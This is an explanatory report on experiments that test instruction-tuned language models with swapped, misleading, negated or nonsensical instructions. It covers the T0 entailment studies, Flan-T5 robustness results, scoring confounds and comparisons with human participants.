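# How fine-tuned models respond to mismatched, repeated or meaningless instructions

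## Instruction tuning and what a corrupted instruction can test

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Usually the examples all come from one task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and the resulting model sorts film reviews. Instruction tuning mixes examples from many tasks and puts a written instruction before each one. Developers hope the model learns to follow instructions in general, including instructions for tasks that were never in its training.

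A high score does not show whether a model followed its instruction. The model might label a review correctly because it was told to, or because every review in its training data came with a label. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the instruction with gibberish or another task's instruction, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the score falls. The test is easy to run, but its results are easy to misread.

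### Prompts, tasks and scores

FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, is an early example of instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture.

A prompt is the text given to a model. In these experiments it has up to three parts: the instruction, some demonstrations (solved examples of the task), and the input to be processed. In a zero-shot test, the prompt has no demonstrations and the model has not been trained on the task. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1,616 tasks, keeps the parts visibly separate. Each prompt opens with a definition of the task, about 57 words long on average, followed by the demonstrations and then the new input. An experimenter can therefore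 replace the definition without changing anything else. This is harder with prompts that wrap the instruction around the input.

A task is called seen if it was in the fine-tuning data and unseen otherwise, but researchers draw the line in different places. The loosest rule excludes only the test dataset itself from training. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type and held out whole clusters, so that a model tested on entailment (does one sentence follow from another?) had trained on no entailment data. For that test, they also excluded paraphrase tasks from training as too similar. Wang and colleagues held out twelve categories containing 154 tasks and removed any training task built from the same source dataset as a test task. The choice matters here because a model can work out what to do from a familiar kind of input alone, whereas on a really new task that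 information may be only in the instruction.

Three scores recur. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference answer. ROUGE-L measures overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, gaps allowed, and comparing its length with the length of both texts. The score is usually given on a scale from 0 to 100.

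ROUGE-L can give a high score to an output that fails the task. If the task is to correct "The dogs barks loudly tonight", a program that copies the sentence unchanged gets four of the five words right and scores 80, though it has corrected nothing and its exact match score is zero. Wang and colleagues warn about this problem for rewriting and error-correction tasks.

### The corruptions

One example input is "The soup was cold and the waiter forgot our order", whose correct label is "negative". The instruction above it can be corrupted in at least eight ways.

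| Version | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The task's own instruction | Decide whether this restaurant review is positive or negative. |
| Mismatched | A well-formed instruction from a different task | Translate this sentence into French. |
| Misleading | An instruction that gives wrong answers if obeyed | Answer positive if the text is about food and negative if it is not. |
| Negated | The original with its demand reversed | Give the label, positive or negative, that does not fit this restaurant review. |
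| Shuffled words | The original's words in random order | negative this whether or review Decide positive restaurant is |
| Random words | Real words with no connection to the task | lantern seven beneath copper drift plural oyster window march |
| Random characters | Strings that are not words | qzt vbrmw xo kpl djwq hs ffyt nc uvrk |
| Repeated character | One symbol over and over | x x x x x x x x x |
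| Empty | No instruction text | (nothing) |

An instruction is mismatched if it comes from a different task, and misleading if obeying it would lower the score. The translation instruction is both. An instruction borrowed from a film-review task would be mismatched but probably not misleading. The line about food is a more revealing test because it keeps the two labels. A model that obeys it writes "positive" and is marked wrong, while a model that ignores it and labels the sentiment writes "negative" and is marked right.

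Shuffling is a milder corruption than it looks, because the words "restaurant", "review", "positive" and "negative" are all still there, and a model could recognise the task from vocabulary alone. *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tests shuffling alongside gentler edits, such as deleting five to ten words or repeating a sentence. Its most severe corruption replaces the whole definition with that of a randomly chosen task.

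Papers differ in what they call each corruption and how much of it they apply. Gu and colleagues call that last replacement an instruction-level shuffle. In *Instructive Decoding* (2023), which uses damaged instructions as a contrast to improve a model's answers, the "random words" condition is by default a single word. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) damages the instructions in the training data rather than at test time, so it addresses a different question.

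Negation needs separate treatment because it changes the right answer. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) used original and negated prompts for nine datasets, asking for the correct answer in one version and an incorrect one in the other. On a two-option question, a model that picks the same option both times gets one right and one wrong, so it averages 50% over the two versions. GPT-3 averaged roughly 50% at every size up to 175 billion parameters. As the models grew, scores on the original prompts rose and scores on the negated ones fell. This pattern does not fit guessing, which would also average 50%. The instruction-tuned models in the study, T0 and InstructGPT, also got worse on negated prompts as they grew.

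Those models date from 2022 or earlier, but newer ones still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) call language models unreliable on negation, but they also found components inside the network that suppress the original answer and promote an alternative. Errors occur when the suppression is too weak. The word "not" therefore has more effect inside the model than the 2022 results suggested. Robot-control models can fail more severely. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) reports that two of three models fine-tuned only on affirmative commands never exceeded 12% success on any task with a negated command, such as putting the clothes in the basket but not the socks.

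### Reading a fall, or the lack of one

For a given model, set of inputs and corruption, instruction sensitivity is a subtraction:

*instruction sensitivity = score with the original instruction − score with the corrupted instruction*

The demonstrations, the inputs and the answer key stay fixed, except that negation changes the answer key, which is why Jang and colleagues looked at the average of the two versions. Zero means that the corruption did not change the model's performance, and a negative value means that the model did better with the corrupted instruction.

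Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, uses "instruction sensitivity" differently, to mean the standard deviation of a model's score across paraphrases of one instruction. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning constant, so a low value is desirable. Corruption removes the meaning, so some drop in the score is desirable. A model whose output never depended on the instruction would score zero on both measures, so stability under paraphrase does not prove comprehension.

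Here are three models on the restaurant task. **All the numbers are invented.**

| | Original | Swapped instruction | Random characters | Sensitivity to swap | Sensitivity to random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 89 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 90 | 12 | 88 | 78 | 2 |
| Model C | 90 | 10 | 14 | 80 | 76 |

Model A scores 90 whatever instruction it receives, so its score is not evidence that it follows instructions. Nor does the score show that the model cannot understand them, because the input alone may reveal the task. A person given a pile of restaurant reviews and two trays marked "positive" and "negative" would sort them without being told. Wei and colleagues found a related effect in FLAN, which beat its untuned parent on only three of seven tasks posed mostly as unfinished text, where an instruction adds little.

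Swapping the instruction ruins Model B's output, while replacing it with gibberish does no harm. The instruction controls the output, since a recognisable request for French produces French. Without a recognisable instruction, the model falls back on whatever the input suggests, which happens to be right here. This control does not show that the model understands the instruction, because a crude association between the word "Translate" and a habit learned in training would produce the same scores. Webson and Pavlick (2021) make the general point in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* that a significant difference between good and bad prompts is "necessary—but not sufficient" for language understanding.

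Model C fails both tests, so it needs the original instruction or something close to it. The instruction may carry information that the input lacks, or the gibberish itself may have disrupted the model. Testing an empty instruction helps distinguish these explanations. If the score recovers when the random characters are deleted, missing information was not the problem. If the score stays low, missing information becomes a more likely explanation, though the model may also be unfamiliar with prompts that have no instruction.

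In all three rows, the score can stay the same even when the model's answers change. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 two-label questions right under each of two instructions could answer as many as 40 of them differently.

### Confounds

Real results are harder to interpret than the invented ones. Gu and colleagues replaced the definition of a grammar-correction task with another task's definition, and an 11-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L score fell from 87.80 to 86.32. This resembles Model A's result, but other factors may have kept the score high. The prompt still included two correct demonstrations, a faulty sentence strongly suggests that it needs correcting, and copying the sentence already earns a high ROUGE-L. The experiment cannot show how much each factor contributed.

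Demonstrations are the easiest of these to measure. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on definitions plus two examples, then tested it on unseen tasks with parts of the prompt missing. It scored 54.3 on ROUGE-L with both parts, 49.0 without the definition, and 42.1 without the examples. The drop of about five points from removing the definition largely reflects how well two examples can stand in for it, so that comparison alone doesn't show how sensitive the model is to an empty instruction.

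Answer labels also indicate the task, though less obviously. FLAN's classification prompts end with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. If an experimenter scrambles the instruction but leaves that list in place, "positive, negative" under a restaurant review still conveys most of the instruction. The style of the labels also affects performance. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models did consistently better when the same options were labelled with numbers rather than letters or Roman numerals.

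Corrupted instructions also differ in whether they keep the original's output format. Webson and Pavlick tested entailment with misleading questions, such as whether the text is sports news. These take a yes or no answer, as the entailment question does, so a model that treats every such prompt as an entailment question still gives answers that the scorer can count. If the corrupted instruction asks for a translation instead, exact match drops to zero. Part of the difference between two corruptions can therefore come from the format alone.

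The scoring procedure can also enlarge or shrink the effect. Some experiments let the model write freely. Others choose the most probable of the permitted labels, so the model can never answer outside them, however strange the instruction. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model Gemma-2 on science questions under twelve prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.28 when scored by comparing answer probabilities and 0.005 when a second language model judged whether the written answer was right. The templates were ordinary rewordings, and nobody has shown that using a model as judge would also remove the effect of a swapped instruction. Still, the result suggests being wary of any large fall in accuracy measured with only one scoring method. Choi found that the choice of method could change the conclusion about fine-tuning even when the model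 produced a valid label more than 99.8% of the time, so formatting errors don't fully explain the differences between methods.

Corrupting an instruction may barely change a score that is already near the bottom or top of the scale. A model that guesses on a two-way question gets 50% whether the instruction is good or bad. Webson and Pavlick describe this as a lack of competence, and for this reason they give little weight to the zero-shot results of their models without instruction tuning, all of which scored barely above chance. The floor can also be higher than expected. On the English test tasks of *Super-NaturalInstructions*, copying the answer from a random demonstration scores 28.5 ROUGE-L. Near the maximum, if a task is easy enough to solve from the input alone, the score will stay high even when the instruction is corrupted.

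The last confound is the oddness of the text. A string of random characters is meaningless, but it is also unlike anything in the fine-tuning data and usually breaks into more tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) than English of the same length. Any of these properties could lower performance. Odd text can also be meaningful. The robot tasks in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) include commands that introduce one object as a "blinket" and another as a "zup" and then ask for the zup to go into the blinket, which anyone can follow. A better control is fluent text of normal length that is useless for the task. Webson and Pavlick used such sentences, including a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

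## T0 on entailment questions with irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick reasoned that a person hired to label data should do better with a clear instruction than with a misleading one, an irrelevant remark or no instruction at all. If models read prompts as instructions, their scores should differ in the same way. Webson and Pavlick tested this on entailment, where a model decides whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). For example, the premise "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" does not imply that anyone has found such weapons there.

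### Templates, models and training examples

The model of most interest was T0, a version of Google's language model T5 that Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned on 39 datasets for *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They excluded every entailment dataset from training because most people can judge entailment without training, and they wanted to know whether a model could too. A variant called T0++ was trained on 55 datasets, again with none on entailment, so entailment was an unseen task for both models. For comparison, Webson and Pavlick tested T5 without instruction tuning, a much smaller model called ALBERT (235 million parameters), and GPT-3 (175 billion).

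The study used more than 30 templates, each of which puts the same text around every premise and hypothesis. Ten are proper instructions, with different wordings of the question of whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Five are moderately misleading, with questions about something related, such as whether the hypothesis is a paraphrase of the premise. Five are extremely misleading, with questions such as whether the text is French. Another five insert a sentence that contains no task, such as a complaint about inflections in Middle English. The rest are empty templates that only join the premise and hypothesis.

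One of the researchers checked 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. A model that took the paraphrase question literally would answer "no" almost every time and score close to chance.

The number of training examples ranged from 0 to 256. To test a template with 32 examples, Webson and Pavlick put 32 solved entailment pairs into that template, fine-tuned the model on them, and tested it on new pairs in the same template. They did this with four different draws of examples. Because the largest T5 and T0 models needed so much memory, Webson and Pavlick ran them only with 0 and 16 examples. They could not fine-tune GPT-3 adequately, so they instead gave it 16 demonstrations in the prompt, in a single run. They took the more probable of "yes" and "no" as the model's answer.

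### Scores with and without training examples

With training examples, irrelevant templates worked as well as proper ones. After 32 examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 had a median accuracy of 75.5% with proper templates and 76.0% with irrelevant ones. ALBERT scored 70.2% and 72.9%. Empty templates did worse, at 69.7% for T0 and 63.2% for ALBERT. GPT-3 showed a wider gap, scoring 65.3% with proper templates and 61.0% with irrelevant ones. The gap was not statistically significant, but with one run per template, a real difference of that size would be easy to miss. Misleading templates showed no consistent pattern across models. T0 did better with the moderately misleading ones, while ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5 did better with the extremely misleading ones.

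Without training examples, most of the models scored barely above chance, so the useful results come from T0 and T0++. The table gives T0++'s median accuracy for each kind of template, with the lowest and highest zero-shot scores in brackets.

| Template | Example of the added text | No training examples | 16 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | Are we justified in saying that …? | 82.3 (77.3–86.6) | 83.2 |
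| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as …? | 73.3 (69.7–76.2) | 81.6 |
| Extremely misleading | Is this grammatically correct? | 65.0 (48.4–77.6) | 80.5 |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. | 50.9 (48.0–72.2) | 82.7 |
| Empty | (nothing) | 62.3 (60.3–64.3) | 75.1 |

The scores in the left-hand column show that the model is quite sensitive to its instruction. Zero-shot T0++ was the only case in the study where proper templates beat every other category by a statistically significant margin. The sensitivity also grew from model to model. The median gap between proper and irrelevant templates was about 8 points for the 3-billion-parameter T0, 13 for the 11-billion-parameter T0, and 31 for T0++, which is the same size as the larger T0 but was trained on more datasets.

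Sixteen training examples removed almost all of that gap. Scores with irrelevant templates rose from 50.9% to 82.7%, within a point of those with proper templates. The examples may have replaced the instruction, since sixteen pairs with correct answers show what the task is, and the model can learn to disregard any fixed sentence between the two texts. The few-shot scores are probably all somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the best version of each model using the same validation pairs on which they report results. That choice may also have narrowed the differences between templates.

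Webson and Pavlick put more weight on individual prompts than on the zero-shot medians. T0++ got 78% of the entailment answers right when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same score as with the proper instruction "Are we justified in saying". Experts wrote the test sentences, all of which are grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. With the prompt containing a complaint about Middle English, T0++ scored 72%, and Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing the same.

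These results come from the ends of the ranges. "Are we justified in saying" was the weakest of the ten proper instructions, and the grammar question was the strongest of the five extremely misleading ones. The Middle English sentence was the best of the irrelevant ones, three of which scored between 48% and 51%. These cases prove that T0++ sometimes performed entailment when prompted to do something else, but they are poor evidence of how often it did so.

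T0++'s low score of 48.4% when asked whether the text was French is hard to interpret. Following the instruction would mean answering "no" every time, which would score 47.3%, but guessing would give nearly the same accuracy, so the model may have been doing either. The published table also gives T0++ and the 3-billion-parameter T0 identical scores, to the last digit, on both empty templates. This could be a copying error, so although T0++ appears to do better with an empty template than with an irrelevant sentence, that comparison needs some caution.

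### Yes and no, cat and dog

The answer words made a bigger difference than the templates. In a second experiment, Webson and Pavlick kept the template fixed and changed the answer words. Some pairs were close in meaning to "yes" and "no", such as "agree" and "disagree". Others were arbitrary, such as "cat" for entailment and "dog" for non-entailment. The reversed condition used "no" for entailment and "yes" for non-entailment.

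Reversing "yes" and "no" with ALBERT's best proper template lowered its median accuracy by 22.2 points after 32 examples. The largest gap between template categories at that point was about 10 points. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned much faster from a template asking whether the paragraph started with "the", answered by "yes" or "no", than from a proper question answered by "cat" or "dog". With many of the arbitrary answer pairs, the models struggled to reach 60% accuracy even after 64 examples. Webson and Pavlick compare this with an experiment in which adults, given no verbal instruction, reached 60% within 18 trials on an arbitrary code of stars and diamonds.

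They conclude that the answer words override the meaning of the template. The cat-and-dog comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its "proper" prompt is incomplete. That prompt is a question about whether something is true, with no explanation that "cat" means yes. The model has to learn this code from the examples, whereas the prompt about "the" uses answer words that already fit entailment. A fairer test would state the code in the instruction.

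The result with reversed labels is partly a good sign, as Webson and Pavlick acknowledge, because a model that connects "yes" with truth should be slow to learn to answer "no" for true statements. But models also learned much more slowly with near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree" or "good" and "bad" than with "yes" and "no", and the gap did not close until 256 examples. Since the near-synonyms fit the questions reasonably well, the models seem to have relied more on two particular words than on an understanding of the question.

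Later work on reversed labels mostly uses demonstrations in the prompt, so it is only roughly comparable to ALBERT's fine-tuning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot learn reversed labels from demonstrations. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned reversed labels on one group of tasks, including some models with little more than a billion parameters.

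### Competence and compliance

Webson and Pavlick discuss two reasons why a model that understands its instructions might score the same with good and bad ones. One is a lack of competence, where the task itself is too hard, and the other is a lack of compliance, where the model ignores the instruction.

On competence, they answer that the models can do the task after a few examples and still do about as well with irrelevant templates. This answer works for entailment but not for their preliminary test on pronouns, where T0 had to say, zero-shot, whether a pronoun referred to a given noun. They found no significant difference between proper questions and absurd ones, such as whether the pronoun had married the noun. But five of the eight absurd questions produced the same accuracy, 63.46%, which suggests that T0 was giving one answer to everything. The best proper question reached only 67.3%,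 so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence about whether T0 understood either kind of question.

A stronger form of the objection is that none of the models were reasoning about entailment at all. If they relied only on superficial patterns in the sentence pairs, an instruction to reason about entailment could not help them. Webson and Pavlick respond with results on HANS, a dataset full of pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. ALBERT, trained on a few ordinary entailment examples, did reasonably well on HANS. It did worse with misleading templates than with proper or irrelevant ones, especially where word overlap suggested the wrong answer. So the misleading text had an effect, and the main test set may have been too easy to show all of it.

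Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, provide newer evidence on this point by leaving the instruction intact and removing words from the input. On Recognizing Textual Entailment, the dataset behind all the scores above, eight language models got 80% to 91% right with intact sentences. With the nouns removed, they kept only 17% to 48% of their margin over chance. A simple classifier that saw just the hypothesis scored 47.7%, slightly below chance, so the wording of the hypothesis alone does not give away the answers. It does in MNLI, another popular entailment dataset, where the same kind of classifier reached 54.3% against a chance level of 33%. The eight models also scored 93% to 98% on newly written pairs designed to avoid such cues. None of this tests T0, and deleting nouns removes word overlap along with meaning. Still, these results make the radical objection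 hard to maintain for current models.

Webson and Pavlick argue that the models did not ignore the templates, because a model that did would score the same with all of them, and these models consistently did worse with empty templates than with proper ones. Webson and Pavlick also consider whether patterns in the examples are simply easier to use than the instruction. Those patterns alone cannot explain the differences between templates, because all the templates came with the same examples.

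That argument shows that the models did not ignore the text completely, but not whether they responded to its meaning or its form. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had some effect. Their irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks and add a question mark after it, while their empty templates have neither. Deleting these marks from the irrelevant templates substantially reduced accuracy for ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T0, though not for T5, so part of the advantage of an irrelevant sentence over no sentence came from the punctuation. Deleting them from proper instructions made no significant difference to ALBERT or T0. Order also mattered, since swapping the premise and hypothesis turned one of ALBERT's better empty templates into its worst.

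### The same prompts given to people

The original argument rested on an untested assumption about people. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, using 504 online participants and lightly edited versions of 22 of the templates. Each participant answered one test question before seeing anything else. For the misleading templates, the researchers picked sentence pairs where the misleading question and the entailment question had opposite answers. This removes the ambiguity in the French result, because an entailment score near zero indicates that the participant or model answered the misleading question, and a score near 100% indicates that they answered the entailment question instead.

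People did the entailment task even when the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence. With the Middle English complaint, they scored 79%. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, scored 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. The pairs were easier than those used in 2021, so the 79% cannot be compared directly with T0++'s earlier 72%. Even so, people commonly did what had seemed hard to imagine a person doing. When they see a passage, a pointless remark and a quoted statement with a question mark, they guess that they should say whether the statement is true.

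People did respond differently from most of the models when the instructions were misleading. They usually did what the prompt asked, so when it asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, they scored 0% on entailment, the correct result for following that instruction. T0++ scored 100%, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. GPT-4 was closest to people across all the misleading templates, but its results varied a lot, and it also scored 100% on this question. Each misleading template had only five sentence pairs, so one changed answer moves a score by 20 points.

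The follow-up also weakens the evidence from training examples. In a small pilot, undergraduates answered 32 questions and learned after each one whether they were right. The correct answer always depended on entailment. A participant given a paraphrase prompt worked out the real task from the feedback. Of two given the grammar question, one worked it out and the other stayed confused. This is too few students to estimate a rate, but it shows that people can also learn entailment under the wrong instruction once they see the answers. The strongest remaining evidence from 2021 is therefore T0++'s zero-shot performance with misleading templates, where it judged entailment even though the prompt contained a different question.

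### How the input reveals an unseen task

T0 was not trained on entailment, so the instruction should have been its main source of information about the task. The format of the question and the scoring offer a fairly simple explanation for why it mattered so little. The premise is a passage, and the hypothesis is a statement about the same people and events, which the quotation marks and question mark turn into a question. The scoring allows only "yes" or "no". Very few tasks fit this format, and the most natural is deciding whether the statement is true, given the passage.

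T0's training also included three datasets for identifying paraphrases, which, like entailment questions, present two texts and ask how they relate. Webson, Raffel and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that paraphrase requires each text to imply the other, whereas entailment runs one way. One of them found almost no true paraphrases among the entailed pairs in two datasets. They also cite evidence that training on paraphrases first can make a model worse at entailment. These points show that the tasks have different answers, but not that their inputs look different, and a familiar layout may be enough to prompt a yes-or-no comparison of two texts. Wei and colleagues were stricter with FLAN and removed paraphrase data from its training when they tested entailment. T0++ was trained on even closer material, because its extra datasets included BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions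 about short passages.

Entailment is therefore unseen only in a fairly weak sense, and it would be a mistake to generalise from it to every unseen task. A swapped definition can ruin the output when the input doesn't make the task clear. Webson, Loo and colleagues note that irrelevant and misleading prompts perform poorly on arithmetic.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original templates on models from 2025 or 2026. The 2023 study is the closest replication, and its best model, GPT-4, is several generations old. Related results suggest that some of the behaviour persists. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) found irrelevant prompts that rival ordinary ones on recent models, but they searched for the best performers, whereas Webson and Pavlick fixed their templates in advance.

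The tendency to do whatever task the input suggests also appears in models larger than T0. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, on instructions such as translating or proofreading an input that itself resembled a task. When the input was a passage followed by a question, the models often answered the question instead, and in some cases their accuracy at the instructed task was zero. The instructions were clear and the models were far more capable than T0++, so neither garbled wording nor a weak model explains the failure.

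## Flan-T5 given a familiar instruction for the wrong task

T0's training data contained no entailment prompts, so Webson and Pavlick's experiments could not show how much a model benefits from wording it was trained on. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) compared instructions from the training data with new ones people had written for the same tasks. They then gave a model familiar instructions for the wrong task.

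### Familiar and new wordings

Sun and colleagues collected 319 new instructions from 36 graduate students in natural language processing, who wrote whatever they expected to work best. The tasks came from the benchmarks MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench, a collaborative collection of 204 tasks, of which this comparison used 14.

The study covered T0++ and two other model families, Flan-T5 (2022) and Alpaca (2023). Flan-T5 is Google's T5 instruction-tuned on the 2022 version of the FLAN collection, and Alpaca is Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with answers. For each family, the researchers searched the training data for general instructions that suit any task of the same type, such as "Pick one category for the following text". A model could therefore have seen an instruction in training without having seen the task it was tested on. The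 model's answer was the permitted answer it rated most probable.

The table shows accuracy with each kind of instruction and the change for each type of task. The last three columns are from BIG-bench.

| Model | Familiar | New | MMLU | Question answering | Two-way classification | Multi-class classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
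| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 |

The overall losses average 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives an average of over five. The text also gives a 6.9-point loss for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, while the table lists 2.2. A version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* submitted to a conference adds significance tests, in which the overall loss is significant for every model except T0++.

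The largest losses come from very few datasets. Alpaca-7B's accuracy on the two multi-class tasks fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. It rose slightly on language identification but fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on Vitamin C, where the model decides whether a Wikipedia passage makes a claim true, false or neither. Guessing among three labels would score 33%, so the new instructions probably pushed Alpaca towards a label that was usually wrong. Vitamin C accounts for about four of the 5.6 points in Alpaca's overall loss. Most of T0++'s loss on two-way classification also comes from one dataset, Winowhy, where accuracy fell from 99.6% to 60.9%.

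Flan-T5's losses are smaller but more widespread. The 11-billion-parameter model did worse with new instructions on seven of the eight question-answering datasets. Its accuracy also varied a lot between the students' wordings, which the average doesn't show. On the task of describing a line of code, its mean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.9%, while the standard deviation across instructions rose from 1.7 to 22.2.

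Larger models did not close the gap. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with five sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. On language identification, the gap grew with each increase in size, from 2.4 points to 7.3. The smallest model's score could not fall much, because it was only 11.9% with familiar instructions, near chance on a question with eleven options. But the gap was already 7.1 points at 3 billion parameters, and it showed no sign of shrinking at 11 billion. The researchers thought that models above 175 billion parameters might do better, but they did not test any.

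Better pretraining did not reliably help either. In the conference submission, Llama 2 scored higher than the original LLaMA when both had Alpaca's fine-tuning, but the gap between familiar and new instructions narrowed on three types of task and widened on three. Adding one demonstration to the prompt helped a little, cutting Alpaca-7B's gap on MMLU from 2.2 points to 1.1, though results with three demonstrations varied a lot depending on the examples drawn.

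New wording also affected tasks the model had seen in training. When the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 summarised news articles from one of its training datasets, new instructions lowered its ROUGE-2 score, which counts matching word pairs, from 41.5 to 32.3. Its BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meaning of two texts, stayed at 95.3. The summaries may have changed in wording or length without getting worse, but BERTScore hardly varied in any condition and may be too coarse to detect a decline.

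### Six kinds of instruction

The main test used Flan-T5-XXL, the 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, on seven BIG-bench datasets. For each dataset, Sun and colleagues searched the training data by hand for the most similar task and used its instructions, a condition they call "closest". For the "incorrect" condition, which this report calls mismatched, they used instructions from the most different task they could find with the same general format, such as choosing one of several categories. They made negated instructions by adding "not" or an equivalent to the closest ones.

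The other instructions were not in the training data. The students wrote some of them, and the person who designed the task wrote one for each dataset. The nonsensical instructions were fluent sentences unrelated to any task, similar to Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant ones. The examples below are for language identification, and the scores are averages over all seven datasets.

| Instruction | Example | Mean accuracy |
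|---|---|---|
| Closest (familiar) | Classify the given news commentary into the language in which it is written | 60.5 |
| Incorrect (familiar) | Given a set of four words, generate the category that the words belong to | 57.4 |
| Newly collected | Given a sentence, select the correct language among the choices | 56.8 |
| Task designer's | Given the sentence: … select the correct language among the choices | 56.4 |
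| Nonsensical | The council of street raccoons demands you respond to their inquisition | 39.3 |
| Negated | The closest instruction, with "is written" changed to "is not written" | 30.0 |

On average, a familiar instruction for the wrong task did slightly better than a new instruction for the right one. Sun and colleagues call this striking and suggest that models of this size may rely too much on having seen an instruction in training. The results for individual datasets are less clear.

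| Dataset | Closest | Incorrect | Newly collected | Task designer's | Nonsensical | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | 93.6 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 40.7 | 28.0 |
| Empirical judgments | 39.2 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 37.4 | 30.9 | 28.1 |
| Conceptual combinations | 78.0 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 11.2 |
| Language identification | 38.9 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 12.4 | 36.9 |
| Logical sequence | 56.9 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
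| Crash blossom | 53.6 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 63.2 | 43.7 | 28.6 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 62.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 60.2 | 49.5 | 65.5 |

Incorrect instructions scored higher than the students' instructions on four datasets and lower on three. They averaged 0.6 points higher, but scores within each condition typically varied by about two points from one instruction to another. Incorrect instructions scored higher than the task designers' instructions on only three datasets. They still averaged one point higher, but only because the designer's prompt did badly on conceptual combinations, a set of questions about the meaning of unusual phrases. Without that dataset, the designers' instructions averaged more than two points higher. The safer conclusion is that correct and incorrect instructions worked about equally well, which is still surprising if the model relies on what its instructions mean.

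By contrast, the model followed the negated instructions on the logical-sequence questions, which ask which of four lists is in chronological order. Told to choose an incorrect answer, it scored 11.8%. Sun and colleagues do not specify which answers counted as correct, but the scores only make sense if the original answer key still applied. If wrong lists had counted as correct, the model would have picked the properly ordered list 88% of the time, compared with 57% when asked for it directly. The low score therefore means that the model was avoiding the right answer. It did much the same on conceptual combinations.

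Negation had almost no effect on language identification or on epistemic reasoning, which is a form of entailment. On epistemic reasoning, the score rose slightly even though the prompt asked for the opposite of the correct answer. Negating the instruction strongly affected Flan-T5's responses on some datasets and barely affected them on others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only recognises familiar text.

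### Useful information in the wrong instruction

The main weakness of the test is that the incorrect instructions had the right output format and usually included the correct list of possible answers. One incorrect instruction for intent recognition, where the model must identify what a user wants, describes the input as the name of an Indian dish and asks the model to classify it. The researchers filled the template's slot for options with the possible intentions. A user's request followed by a list of intentions leaves little doubt about the task, and Flan-T5 scored 93.1% with the incorrect instructions.

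Most of the nonsensical prompts contained only a meaningless sentence and the input. The scoring still restricted the model to permitted answers, but the prompt did not list them. Accuracy on intent recognition fell to 40.7%. Much of the 18-point average gap between incorrect and nonsensical instructions may therefore come from the missing options, whether or not the model recognised the wording.

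Logical sequence is an exception because its nonsensical prompts included the four lists and their letters. The model still scored only 34.4% with nonsense, compared with 49.4% with incorrect instructions, so missing options cannot fully explain the gap. But some of those incorrect instructions were to answer a multiple-choice question about mathematics or physics, which gave the right question format despite naming the wrong subject.

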